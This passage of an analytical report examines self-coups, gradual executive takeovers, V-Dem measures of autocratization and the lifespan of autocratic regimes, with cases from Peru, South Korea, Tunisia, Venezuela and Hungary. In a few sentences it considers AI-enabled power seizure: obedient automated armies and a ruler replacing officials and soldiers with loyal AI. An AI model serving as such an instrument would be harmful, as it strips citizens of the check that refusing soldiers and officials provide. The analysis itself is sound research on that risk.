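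Most self-coups happen in autocracies. These account for 53 of the 83 autocoups Zhu counts, and 110 of the 148 in another tally that ran to the beginning of 2021. But democracies account for 36% of Zhu's autocoups and only 20% of ordinary coups. Of the 30 autocoups in democracies, 29 took place under presidential constitutions. Much of that pattern comes from Zhu's definition, since prime ministers rarely have a term limit to evade, so it is weaker evidence against presidential government than it appears.

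A third of Chin and Wright's 46 cases, or about 15, occurred in the past decade. If the world had roughly 90 democracies throughout, that comes to 1.7 attempts a year per 100 democracies, of which about 1.4 succeeded. Successful coups have occurred at about 0.7 a year per 100 countries of all types of government since 2011. A forecaster who used only a list of coups would therefore miss what has recently been the more common danger in democracies.

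Zhu attributes the high success rate to advantages leaders already have: state resources, influence over courts and security services, time to win people over, and often a legal pretext. An ordinary coup needs soldiers to break with the chain of command, but a self-coup relies on people who already take orders from the leader, so it succeeds unless enough of them refuse.

Part of the gap may also come from how researchers find cases. A president who suggests a third term and drops the idea when the party objects may never appear in a dataset, while one who gets the third term almost certainly will. Success also doesn't always lead to dictatorship. Zhu's successful cases include Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who won the right to run for a second term as president of Brazil, served it and left office.

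Success rates also differed by method. All 17 leaders who abolished term limits or declared themselves leader for life succeeded, as did 26 of the 37 who sought a re-election that the rules had barred. Zhu thinks the most flagrant methods work so well because only leaders who already dominate the state attempt them. His table shows no successes among three leaders who refused to accept an election defeat, though his text gives one in four. Either way, the group is too small to estimate a success rate.

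### From soldiers to elected leaders

Between 1789 and 2008, coups ended twice as many democracies as elected leaders did, but in recent decades takeovers by elected leaders have been more common. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019) examines every case from 1973 to 2018 in which Freedom House, an American organisation, downgraded a country from Free to Partly Free, or from either to Not Free. Of 197 downgrades, 88 were what Svolik calls executive takeovers, in which elected incumbents subvert democracy, and 46 were military coups. Another 50 involved civil conflict, political instability or unelected rulers, and the remaining 13 fit none of the categories he lists. Takeovers were only slightly more common than coups before the 1990s, but since the 2000s they have made up four in five breakdowns.

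Elected leaders can account for a rising share of democratic breakdowns without posing a rising risk. If two elected leaders a year subvert their democracies, decade after decade, while successful coups against democracies fall from two a year to one every two years, the leaders' share rises from 50% to 80% even though democracies have become safer. Bermeo's figures show that the chance of a coup against a democracy has dropped sharply since the 1960s, so the decline in coups explains at least part of the shift. Freedom House's ratings also favour takeovers by elected leaders, because a drop from Free to Partly Free requires much less than the end of democracy.

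Researchers disagree about whether self-coups are becoming more common. Bermeo counted five in the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and only one, in Niger, from 2000 to 2013. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust 2018) also described them as declining. But Chin and Wright find more in the past decade than in any other since 1945. Bermeo's data end before most of that decade. She also counts only cases in which the leader suspended the constitution outright, and only about one in five of the leaders in Chin and Wright's data did so. Leaders may now prefer illegal methods that leave the constitution formally in force.

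### Who went along and who refused

On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, whose party lacked a majority in Congress, dissolved the legislature, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree. The armed forces publicly backed him, soldiers kept legislators out of the Congress building, and polls showed that most Peruvians approved. Under foreign pressure he held elections for a new congress, which wrote a constitution that let him run again. He won in 1995 and governed until a corruption scandal drove him out in 2000.

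Pedro Castillo, another Peruvian president with a hostile Congress, tried to do the same on 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him. He announced on television that he was dissolving it and would govern by decree. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support him. Congress met anyway and removed him by 101 votes to 6, and police arrested him the same day.

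South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, after the opposition had won a landslide in that year's parliamentary election. No South Korean president had done so since 1979 (Diritti Comparati, *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*). GIGA (2025), a German research institute, finds that Yoon had politicised the security forces. His decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*). Police sealed off the Assembly and special forces stormed the building (The Political Quarterly).

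But crowds gathered quickly, and the soldiers were reluctant to attack them, according to a commentary published by ArcaMax. Shortly after 1 a.m., the 190 legislators who had got inside, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon said he would withdraw it. The South Korean constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it, which means 151 votes. If the soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190, the vote would have fallen one short. This supports the view in *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* that the country's democracy barely survived. Forethought's worry about automated armies also applies most directly to this case, because machines that obeyed the president would not have had the soldiers' reluctance to attack a crowd.

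Yoon's party protected him at first, when most of its members boycotted an impeachment vote on 7 December and the motion failed. A week later the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the election to replace him that June with 49% of the vote, while the candidate of Yoon's party got 41%. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Chin and Wright found that failed self-coups usually end a leader's career. Only one leader whose self-coup failed, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in office for more than a year afterward.

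President Kais Saied's takeover in Tunisia began as a self-coup and continued step by step, much as aggrandizement does. On 25 July 2021 he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and soldiers blocked the entrance to the building. Many Tunisians, angry about the economy and the pandemic, celebrated in the streets. South Korea's legislators voted to lift martial law within three hours of its declaration, but Tunisia's waited eight months before meeting online to repeal Saied's decrees. He responded by dissolving parliament, having already dissolved the council that protected the independence of judges. In July 2022 he won a referendum on a new constitution that greatly increased his powers, with a turnout of about 30%.

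Hugo Chávez took control of Venezuela's institutions gradually, without needing to send soldiers to close the legislature. Voters approved a new constitution in 1999, his first year in office. His allies enlarged the supreme court in 2004 and filled the new seats, and in 2009 voters abolished term limits. When the opposition won the legislature in 2015, under Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro, the court blocked its laws, and in 2017 an assembly of government supporters took over the legislature's powers. Svolik points out that Venezuela had been one of Latin America's richest and longest-lived democracies.

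Some of Chávez's opponents made it easier for him to concentrate power. Officers removed him for two days in April 2002, which gave him a reason to purge the army, and the main opposition parties boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left his supporters with every seat. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* examines how far the opposition's strategy determines whether a democracy survives a leader who tries to expand his own power. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not, and emphasises the leaders' mistakes. In the surviving democracies, leaders lost their positions through major policy blunders and miscalculations. Such comparisons risk hindsight bias, because a gamble is more likely to be judged a blunder if it failed.

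In all of these cases, the outcome depended on whether soldiers, officials and legislators went along. Chin and Wright likewise conclude that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. But these people also consider whether the leader is likely to succeed. Fujimori was popular when he closed Congress and Castillo was not, and their generals may have been responding to that. So, as in ordinary coups, refusal can result from a leader's weakness as well as cause the attempt to fail. In a gradual takeover, people have to refuse earlier and over smaller matters. Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and found that the small steps themselves divide and disorient the opposition. They also stress the leader's control of the legislature, which Fujimori, Castillo and Yoon all lacked when they tried to seize power suddenly.

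### Why voters accept it

Voters in a democracy can remove a leader who attacks its institutions, yet Chávez, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Erdoğan in Turkey all won elections while attacking them. Svolik doubts that their voters were indifferent to democracy, since 70% to 90% of Venezuelans throughout the 2000s agreed that democracy is the best system of government, or with similar statements. He also doubts that voters failed to notice the attacks, because the press and the opposition in Hungary and Turkey had complained about them for years.

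He argues instead that polarization makes it harder for voters to punish a leader, because those who detest the other party's policies would have to vote for them to defend democracy. To test this, he and his collaborators asked representative samples of voters in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States to choose between two invented candidates, each with a party, a set of policies and personal characteristics. Some candidates also had an undemocratic proposal, such as firing government employees who did not support the candidate's party in Turkey, or having fewer polling stations in areas that favour the other side in the United States. Because the researchers assigned these proposals at random, the difference in votes between otherwise identical candidates measures how much voters punish them.

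Undemocratic candidates lost up to 35% of the vote, but much less when the two candidates' parties or policies were far apart. Americans in both main parties were more lenient towards their own side's undemocratic candidates. In Venezuela in 2016, a narrow majority of all voters preferred a right-wing candidate who would make the biased electoral commission independent over a left-wing one who would leave it biased, but most left-wing voters preferred the left-wing candidate. Moderates punished undemocratic candidates most, although on standard survey questions they valued democracy no more than strong partisans did. Yoon's party won 41% of the vote six months after he declared martial law, which fits this pattern, though some of those voters had opposed what he did.

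*Why Democracies Survive* objects that bitter partisanship and executive aggrandizement rarely produce an autocracy by themselves. It argues that national wealth and competition between parties usually stop even determined demagogues, and that democracies that backslide have survived more often than they have broken down. V-Dem's researchers, who count episodes of decline differently, find that most democracies that start to slide do break down. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't contradict Svolik's experiments, which measure whether voters punish a candidate, not whether a democracy ends. Polarization can explain why leaders get away with the first steps toward autocracy even if it doesn't determine how many go on to establish one. Venezuela, Svolik's example of a rich, old democracy that fell, was rich only by Latin American standards.

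### An event without a date

A researcher can date Fujimori's self-coup to 5 April 1992, though Zhu dates it to the 1993 constitution, which first allowed Fujimori to run again. A gradual takeover is much harder to date. Possible dates for Turkey's include the 2010 referendum, the 2014 judicial law, the 2017 referendum that gave the president sweeping executive powers, and 2018, when Freedom House lowered the country to Not Free. By 2018 Erdoğan had led the government or the state for more than a decade. Stokes, in *Trash-Talking Democracy*, places backsliding between ordinary government and a military coup, and no law or decree marks the point at which ordinary government becomes backsliding.

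Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold. Suppose a country scores 0.70 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, and its score falls by 0.03 every year. A researcher who records a breakdown when the score drops below 0.50 dates it to the seventh year, and one who uses a threshold of 0.40 dates it to the eleventh. If the leader loses an election in the ninth year and the score recovers, only the first researcher records a breakdown. A third, who looks for a fall of 0.05 or more within one year, never records one.

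This choice has a large effect on totals. *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rau and Stokes 2024) counts democratic erosion in about two dozen countries this century. Baturo and Tolstrup's list of 279 takeovers, which Zhu cut down, is far longer, partly because it goes back to 1913 and covers autocracies, but also because it includes any event in which a ruler significantly reduces the limits on his or her power.

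We also can't calculate a success rate for gradual takeovers the way Zhu does for autocoups, because the failures mostly go uncounted. A failed coup leads to arrests and often deaths, but a president who packs one court, loses the next election and leaves office looks much like any other defeated politician.

The lists also omit recent takeovers that haven't finished. If two leaders a year begin a takeover and each needs ten years to cross the threshold for being counted, about twenty uncounted takeovers are under way at any time. In that case, comparing the past five years of coups with the past five years of takeovers would mean comparing recent coups with takeovers that began ten to fifteen years ago.

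## Episodes of autocratization and how often democracy breaks down

A list of completed takeovers leaves out leaders who tried and failed and those who are still trying. V-Dem's researchers avoid this by recording declines in democracy from the year they start, whether or not the democracy survives. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which V-Dem now uses for its yearly list of countries that are becoming less democratic.

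### How V-Dem identifies an episode

The method uses the Electoral Democracy Index, which rates each country from 0 to 1 every year on its elections and its freedoms of expression and association. An episode of autocratization begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode is over once the score goes five years without another fall of 0.01, rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, or rises by 0.10 in total over five years. Its end date is the last year in which the score fell by at least 0.01.

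Suppose a country has these scores:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The decline starts in year 1, but the total fall does not pass 0.10 until year 5. V-Dem's researchers would list the country only then, and they would date the episode back to year 1. The rise of 0.04 in year 6 ends the episode. If the recovery had come a year earlier, the total fall would have been 0.07 and the researchers would not have recorded an episode.

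The delay can be much longer than in this example. Nord and colleagues did not add Croatia and Cambodia to the list until the data for 2025, though they date the declines from 2012 and 2015. Any count for the latest year therefore probably misses some countries whose decline has already begun.

When an episode starts in a democracy, Maerz and colleagues count it as a breakdown if the country became a closed autocracy. They also count it if the country became an electoral autocracy and either held an election that was not free and fair or stayed in that category for five years. India stopped qualifying as a democracy in the 1970s, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency, but she lost free elections in 1977. They call this a preempted breakdown and count India among the democracies that survived. They date Turkey's decline from 2007 and its breakdown to 2014, before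 the 2017 referendum that gave Erdoğan sweeping powers.

V-Dem's yearly classification of governments has no such extra condition. Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* (2026) names three countries that dropped from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy in 2025 (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia) and three that moved the other way (Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria). V-Dem places all six so close to the line that they may belong on the other side. Counting every drop as a breakdown gives a rate of 3 in 88 for 2025, or 3.4%, but some of those three countries may be back above the line next year.

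V-Dem and Polity disagree about which countries were democracies and which of them broke down. Maerz and colleagues count 65 breakdowns between 1900 and 2019 using V-Dem data, but Polity also shows a breakdown during the same episode for only 30 of them. Polity shows another 22 in countries that V-Dem already rated as autocracies when the decline began.

### How often declines begin

Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founder, counted 105 episodes of autocratization in 75 countries over the past 25 years (2026, summarised by Nord and colleagues). With about 179 countries, that is some 4,500 country-years, a rate of 2.3% a year. A country already in an episode can't begin another, so if about 28 countries were in one at any given time (a rough average of V-Dem's counts), the rate for the rest was nearer 2.8%. In *A New Way of Measuring Shifts Toward Autocracy*, Lührmann and Lindberg (2019) had counted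 75 episodes since 1994, or about 1.7% a year.

Episodes of autocratization are spread more evenly across countries than coups are. If every country had faced a 2.3% risk each year, about 45% would have had at least one episode in 25 years, and 42% actually did. The same calculation for coup attempts gave 91%, but about half of countries had one. The worldwide average is therefore a better guide to a country's risk of autocratization than to its risk of a coup.

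These counts include autocracies that became harsher. *How democracies prevail* (Boese-Schlosser, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) covers only democracies and treats their survival as two steps, avoiding a decline and stopping one that has begun. It finds that democracies have been good at avoiding declines since 1900, but much less so since the end of the Cold War. It counts 59 episodes of decline since 1993. If that count runs to 2019 and there were about 85 democracies in an average year, the rate is roughly 2.5 episodes per 100 democracies a year.

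The yearly risk of breakdown is the chance that a decline begins times the chance that it ends in breakdown. Maerz and colleagues put the second figure at 77%, so the yearly risk is about 1.9%, or 44% over thirty years. Treisman's data give a similar rate. Using V-Dem's ratings, he found 40 breakdowns from 2000 to 2018, or 2.3% a year across about 90 democracies. Both rates are too high for an old, rich democracy. Treisman's model, using the same ratings, estimated the American risk in 2018 at 0.07%.

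Boese-Schlosser and colleagues find that richer democracies seem less likely to begin a decline, but no more likely to survive one once it has started. Strong courts and a history of strong democratic institutions are associated with greater resilience. A forecaster who lowers the chance of a decline because a country is rich shouldn't also use its wealth to lower the chance that a decline, once begun, ends in breakdown.

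Breakdown rates also overlap with coup rates. Since 1946, more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown included at least one coup, according to Maerz and colleagues, and none of the democracies that survived an episode had a successful coup during it. The coups usually came near the end of a decline. A forecaster who adds the yearly rate of coups against democracies to the yearly rate of breakdown will count these cases twice unless they first remove the coups from one of the rates.

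### Why estimates of breakdown differ

Published figures on the outcomes of democratic decline range from a survival rate of one in five to others that sound much more hopeful. One of these comes from *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), a working paper published as a journal article in 2025. It counts an episode as reversed if a recovery of at least 0.10 on the same index begins within five years of the end of the decline.

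| Source | Episodes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues, 2026 report | Under way in 2025, began in a democracy | 15 of 28 have broken down (54%) |
| Maerz and colleagues | Finished by 2019, began in a democracy | 65 of 84 broke down (77%) |
| Boese-Schlosser and colleagues | Began in a democracy | About four in five broke down |
| Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues | Finished by 2022, any type of government | 98 of 204 reversed (48%) |
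| Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues | The same, since the mid-1990s | 32 of 46 reversed (70%) |

The 77% and the four in five are close because they come from the same dataset, so neither is independent evidence for the other. The 54% is lower partly because many of those episodes are recent. Of the 13 democracies that had not broken down, 8 had been on V-Dem's list for two years or less. Without those eight, 15 of 20 broke down, or 75%. That overstates the rate, because it excludes the recent survivors but keeps any recent breakdowns.

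A list of current episodes also leaves out countries whose decline has ended. Türkiye and Russia are no longer on it because they have settled into stable autocracy, and Brazil and Poland are missing because they are recovering. The effect of these omissions depends on how long each kind of episode lasts. Suppose two democracies begin to decline every year. One recovers after four years. The other breaks down after six, and its score then keeps falling for some time before it settles. The true breakdown rate is 50%. The table shows what a researcher would find by counting only the episodes under way in a given year.

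| Years of further decline after breakdown | Episodes under way | Already broken down | Apparent breakdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 6 | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

The yearly list makes democracy look safer than it is if autocrats stop consolidating power soon after they win, and more fragile than it is if they continue for decades. Serbia became an autocracy in 2014 and is still becoming less democratic, so some cases resemble the lower rows.

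The sample of finished episodes is also biased, because the method excludes any decline that stops before it reaches 0.10. A democracy that lost 0.06 and then voted its leader out is not counted as an episode or as a survivor, which raises the breakdown rate. V-Dem's Watchlist of countries close to an episode shows that such cases exist. Four of the ten countries added in 2025 had been on the previous year's Watchlist, and Watchlist countries that recover are left out of the breakdown figures.

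The high breakdown rate and the high reversal rate are both correct, because a country can break down and then recover. Of the 44 reversed episodes that began in a democracy, 39 passed through autocracy first, and nearly all of those countries became democracies again. Comparing those 39 with the 65 breakdowns suggests that about 60% of breakdowns were reversed. On that basis, 26 of the 84 declining democracies, or 31%, ended in an autocracy that lasted beyond the five-year limit. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover slightly different years and used different editions of the data. It would put the average democracy's yearly risk of a lasting breakdown at about 0.8%, less than half its risk of any breakdown.

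The five-year limit affects which cases count as reversed. Argentina had two military dictatorships that each lasted about seven years, beginning in 1966 and 1976. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues count only the first as reversed, because democracy began to return five years after the decline had stopped, compared with six years in the second case. They chose five years because most countries hold an election within that time, and they admit that the choice is arbitrary.

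The 70% for recent decades is also uncertain because 40 episodes were still under way when the study ended in 2022. If none of them reverses, the share reversed since the mid-1990s will be 32 of 86, or 37%, and if all do, it will be 84%. Quick recoveries finish sooner than slow declines, so reversals are probably overrepresented among the finished cases. Some reversals also don't last, as in Zambia, the working paper's opening example of a recovery, which was one of three countries that V-Dem moved back into the autocratic category in 2025.

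### Three waves of autocratization

Researchers often group these declines into waves, periods when many countries become less democratic at once. Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026) gives Lindberg's dates for three of them. The first ran from the mid-1920s to the early 1940s, the second covered most of the 1960s and 1970s, and the third began in the late 1990s and is still under way. The current wave has lasted longer and reached more countries than the first, but it has moved more slowly and usually been less violent.

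Outcomes have also varied over time. Many reversals in the 1940s happened in countries that other armies liberated from occupation by Germany or its allies. In the 1960s and 1970s, autocrats such as Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Augusto Pinochet in Chile more often stayed in power, and Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues suggest that Cold War support from abroad helped them. Before 1994, 42% of finished episodes were reversed. A forecaster who applies the recent 70% rate to the coming decades assumes that foreign governments will keep giving autocrats less help than they did during the Cold War.

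Whether the current wave has peaked is unclear. The number of countries in decline reached 50 in 2021 and was 44 in 2025, after 11 episodes ended and 10 new ones appeared. Nord and colleagues write that only four of the 11 that ended were good news for democracy, and that later rounds of data may add countries to the 2025 total. Not-Ship quotes Lindberg as seeing "no sign of cresting". But Freedom House's ratings point towards a slowdown. Re: Russia reports that conditions worsened in an average of 69 countries a year from 2015 to 2020 and 52 a year since.

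### The dispute over whether democracy is declining

Most of these numbers depend on experts' judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged them in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), using indicators that researchers can record with little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and attacks on journalists. These indicators showed little worldwide decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage of threats to democracy. They accepted that leaders might instead be undermining democracy in ways that researchers can detect only by judgement, but thought the existing evidence did not establish this.

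Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that supposedly objective indicators also involve choices and capture only part of what democracy means. They found little sign in V-Dem's data that its experts had become more pessimistic. Levitsky and Way (2024), in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, are more sympathetic to the challenge. They argue that research on democracy has swung from extreme optimism in the 1990s to extreme pessimism, and that these swings have led to mistaken claims about the state of the world.

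The disagreement over the worldwide average concerns a small change. V-Dem's average country score on its broader Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by about 0.04, or 10%, from its 2012 peak of 0.41. Weighting countries by population gives a fall of 30% since 2003, largely because of India and other populous countries. Little and Meng's case is strongest against the country average, since a modest shift in experts' mood could produce a change of 0.04. V-Dem describes this fall as statistically significant since 2020, but that doesn't rule out such a shift, because the margin of error reflects disagreement among experts and stays the same if they all become more pessimistic together.

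A shared mood is a much weaker explanation for the largest declines. Hungary's score has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, while 18 countries are improving. Some declines also involve coups, which can be identified without expert judgment. Seven of the 44 countries on the 2025 list had successful coups between 2020 and 2025: Burkina Faso, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Myanmar and Niger.

The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Over the past decade, V-Dem's experts recorded a substantial decline in freedom of expression in 44 countries and an improvement in 11. For clean elections, the figures were 22 and 7. V-Dem's data therefore show less decline in elections, which Little and Meng's indicators cover best, than in media freedom. A count of jailed or murdered journalists would miss editors who censor themselves. A ruling party can also lose an election it rigged, so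 regular defeats of governments are evidence that voters can still remove leaders, but not that leaders have stopped trying to prevent it.

Treisman's test gives Little and Meng some support, because breakdowns after 1999 far exceeded his simpler model's prediction only when he used V-Dem's ratings. Either V-Dem's experts have become stricter or they notice declines that the other ratings miss. Cassani (2024), in *Reassessing the Wave of Autocratization Hypothesis*, compared several ways of defining and measuring autocratization and found a trend with every method, though its size varied.

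The newer rounds of V-Dem data can't settle the matter on their own, because they come from the same kind of expert ratings that Little and Meng question. The recent coups and Yoon's declaration of martial law are better evidence that threats to democracy are real, though they provide little information about the gradual declines that make up most of V-Dem's list.

Pessimistic ratings would affect the rate of onset more than the rate of breakdown. If one in five recorded declines in democracies reflected only experts' pessimism, and none of these ended in breakdown, the onset rate would fall from 2.5% a year to 2%. The share of declines ending in breakdown would rise from 77% to 96%, and the yearly risk of breakdown would still be 1.9%. That risk would be lower only if pessimistic ratings had also caused some democracies to be classified as autocracies, which is most likely for the countries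 that V-Dem itself finds hard to classify.

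## How long seized power is held

A rough estimate from V-Dem's data is that 60% of the democracies that broke down later began to recover. The harm from a seizure of power therefore depends largely on how long the new rulers stay in power. Researchers measure this in three ways, which give typical durations of 7 to 28 years.

### Leaders, regimes and spells

A leader's tenure is the time one person holds power. A regime lasts as long as the same group governs under the same basic rules, and it can include several leaders. An autocratic spell is an unbroken run of years without democracy, and it can contain several regimes. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, give Iran as an example. Iran has had one autocratic spell since 1925 but two regimes, the monarchy of the two Pahlavi shahs and, since 1979, the Islamic Republic.

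Most figures on leaders come from Archigos, a dataset by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza that records when and how each country's leaders took and left office, and what happened to them afterwards. Geddes and colleagues built a separate dataset of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. A regime begins when someone takes power undemocratically, or when an elected government changes the rules to limit competition. It ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when force puts a different group in charge, or when the rulers themselves change who is allowed to lead.

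| What is measured | Typical length |
|---|---|
| A dictator's time until removal, from Archigos | 7 years |
| An autocratic regime | 14 years |
| An autocratic spell, from a dataset that sorts governments into democracies and dictatorships | 23 years |
| An autocratic spell, from Polity scores | 28 years |

Estimating how long autocratic regimes last from their leaders' time in power would underestimate it by about half. Using spells, or continuous periods of autocratic rule, would overestimate it because many spells include more than one dictatorship.

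Lifespans also depend on who holds power.

| Regime type | Who controls policy and the choice of leader | Typical lifespan | Leader's yearly risk of removal, compared with the regime's risk of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Senior officers who can restrain one another | 8 years | 16–20% against 13% |
| Personalist | One ruler, in uniform or not | 8 years | About the same |
| Dominant-party | A ruling party | About 23 years | More than double |
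| Monarchy | A royal family | About 23 years | 5% against 2% |

The 8-year figure is a median for military and personalist regimes combined. The 23-year figure is approximate, because Geddes and colleagues report only that the other two types last about as long as spells do. The figures for monarchies are especially uncertain, because only 12 monarchies ended during the period.

Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010. The other 226 ended over 4,587 country-years, a rate of 4.9% a year. If these yearly risks stayed constant, regimes would survive as follows.

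| Yearly risk of ending | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military) | 25% | 1.5% | About one in a million |
| 4.9% (average autocracy) | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 2% (monarchy) | 82% | 55% | 13% |

The middle row is too pessimistic about long periods because, as with democracies, the fragile regimes tend to fall first.

Other researchers set a lower threshold for a change of regime. *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, describes a dataset of more than 2,000 regimes since the French Revolution. The dataset splits the shahs' rule in Iran at the Allied invasion of 1941 and again at the 1953 coup, so a regime that lasted 54 years in one dataset becomes three in the other, none longer than 26 years. Bolivia has had 43 changes of regime since 1825, an average of one every four and a half years, while Oman's sultanate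 has lasted for centuries.

The link between a regime's type and its lifespan is also open to question. *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival* (Nygård and Knutsen, 2015) mainly examines why governments between democracy and autocracy last the shortest time. After accounting for how democratic a regime is, it finds no robust difference in lifespan between military and single-party rule. A ruler who survives for twenty years also has time to build a party, so a regime's long life may partly explain its type.

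### How dictators lose office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, meaning people who worked for the dictator, removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The 303 were about two thirds of all the dictators who served, so insiders removed roughly 45% of all dictators.

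Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, argue that popular protest accounts for a growing share of dictators' exits. They attribute part of the fall in coups to the end of the Cold War, when Western governments' priorities changed. Protest's share may have risen only because there were fewer coups, just as fewer coups raised the share of democratic breakdowns caused by elected leaders.

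The fall of a dictator usually leaves a dictatorship in place. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy. The odds of democracy improved after 1990, when about two thirds of the dominant-party regimes that fell and about half of the personalist ones became democracies.

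How a regime ends matters even more for whether democracy follows. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, revolts or invasions became democracies, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or changes the rulers made themselves. Force may not directly cause this difference, since regimes that opponents can remove only by force probably differ in other ways too.

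Personalist rulers have the most to fear from losing power. After leaving office, 69% of them faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of dominant-party leaders. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personalist rulers escaped punishment, compared with 80% of dominant-party leaders. Personalist rulers therefore have little reason to negotiate, and opponents ended more than 80% of their regimes by force.

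A ruler who used AI to replace officials and soldiers would probably resemble a personalist dictator more than a party or a junta, since one person would make the decisions. Personalist regimes have tended to be short and to end violently. This is reassuring only if the causes of their short duration, such as disloyal guards and the lack of a party to organise support, would also apply to a ruler with loyal machines.

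How someone takes power also affects how long he keeps it. Leaders of military regimes, many of whom took power in coups, face a 16–20% yearly risk of removal. At that rate, half would be gone within three or four years. Zhu finds that leaders who came to power by coup have shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than leaders who overstayed their terms. Selection explains some of that gap, since a president can overstay only after surviving a full term, while some coup leaders fall within weeks. Bashir's thirty years in Sudan were unusual for a coup leader. Presidents and prime ministers who concentrate power gradually may be a better guide than coup leaders to an AI-enabled seizure by a sitting leader.

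### Hungary after 2010

Hungary is a good test of whether a gradual takeover lasts, because Viktor Orbán had sixteen years in power and, for most of them, enough seats to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. His party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote and two thirds of the seats in 2010. It passed a new constitution, filled the courts and the prosecution service with allies, and helped friendly businessmen buy much of the press. A new electoral law favoured the largest party, and in 2014 Fidesz won 67% of the seats with 45% of the vote.

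Fidesz also designed its system to outlast its time in office, according to Carothers (2026) in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* It greatly increased the number of subjects covered by cardinal laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change. It also gave a Budget Council of its own appointees a veto over the budget. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) notes that a veto could have led to the dissolution of parliament.

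In April 2026 Orbán lost anyway. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz fell from 135 to 52, according to CBS News' *Péter Magyar sworn in as Hungary's prime minister, ending Viktor Orbán's rule*. Magyar took office on 9 May. He had been a Fidesz insider until 2024. Most of the dictators Svolik studied also faced a threat from their own camp, but Magyar needed voters instead of troops. Carothers names corruption as a primary reason support for Fidesz collapsed. The system Fidesz had built to turn a lead in votes into a two-thirds majority now benefited Tisza.

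Hungary's takeover lasted sixteen years if counted from 2010, slightly longer than the median autocratic regime. But V-Dem stopped rating Hungary a democracy only in 2018, which gives an autocracy of eight years. The government's election defeat doesn't settle whether Hungary was a democracy all along, because Geddes and colleagues' rules allow for an autocracy that ends when the opposition wins an election and takes office. The answer matters little for forecasts of lasting breakdown, since Hungary counts as either a reversed breakdown or no breakdown.

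The size of Tisza's victory decided how much of the old system the party could remove. Changing Hungary's constitution takes 133 seats, so if Tisza had won nine fewer, it would have faced Fidesz's cardinal laws, the Budget Council and, until 2029, a hostile president. Poland's opposition won in 2023 without enough seats to override a president allied with the previous government, and he blocked much of the new government's attempt to restore the courts. Defeating an elected autocrat may therefore end his rule but leave many of his appointees in place for years.

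Tisza moved fast. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning. On 13 July parliament passed a much larger constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, as Euromaidan Press' *Hungary votes to remove Orbán-loyal president as Magyar dismantles Fidesz system* (2026) reports. The amendment:

- ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024;
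- shortened the terms of Constitutional Court judges and restored an age limit of 70, which cost four of the fifteen their seats, including the court's president;
- let the court review budget and tax laws again, a power Fidesz had restricted in 2010;
- took the budget, state assets and some other subjects out of the cardinal laws and abolished the Budget Council's veto;
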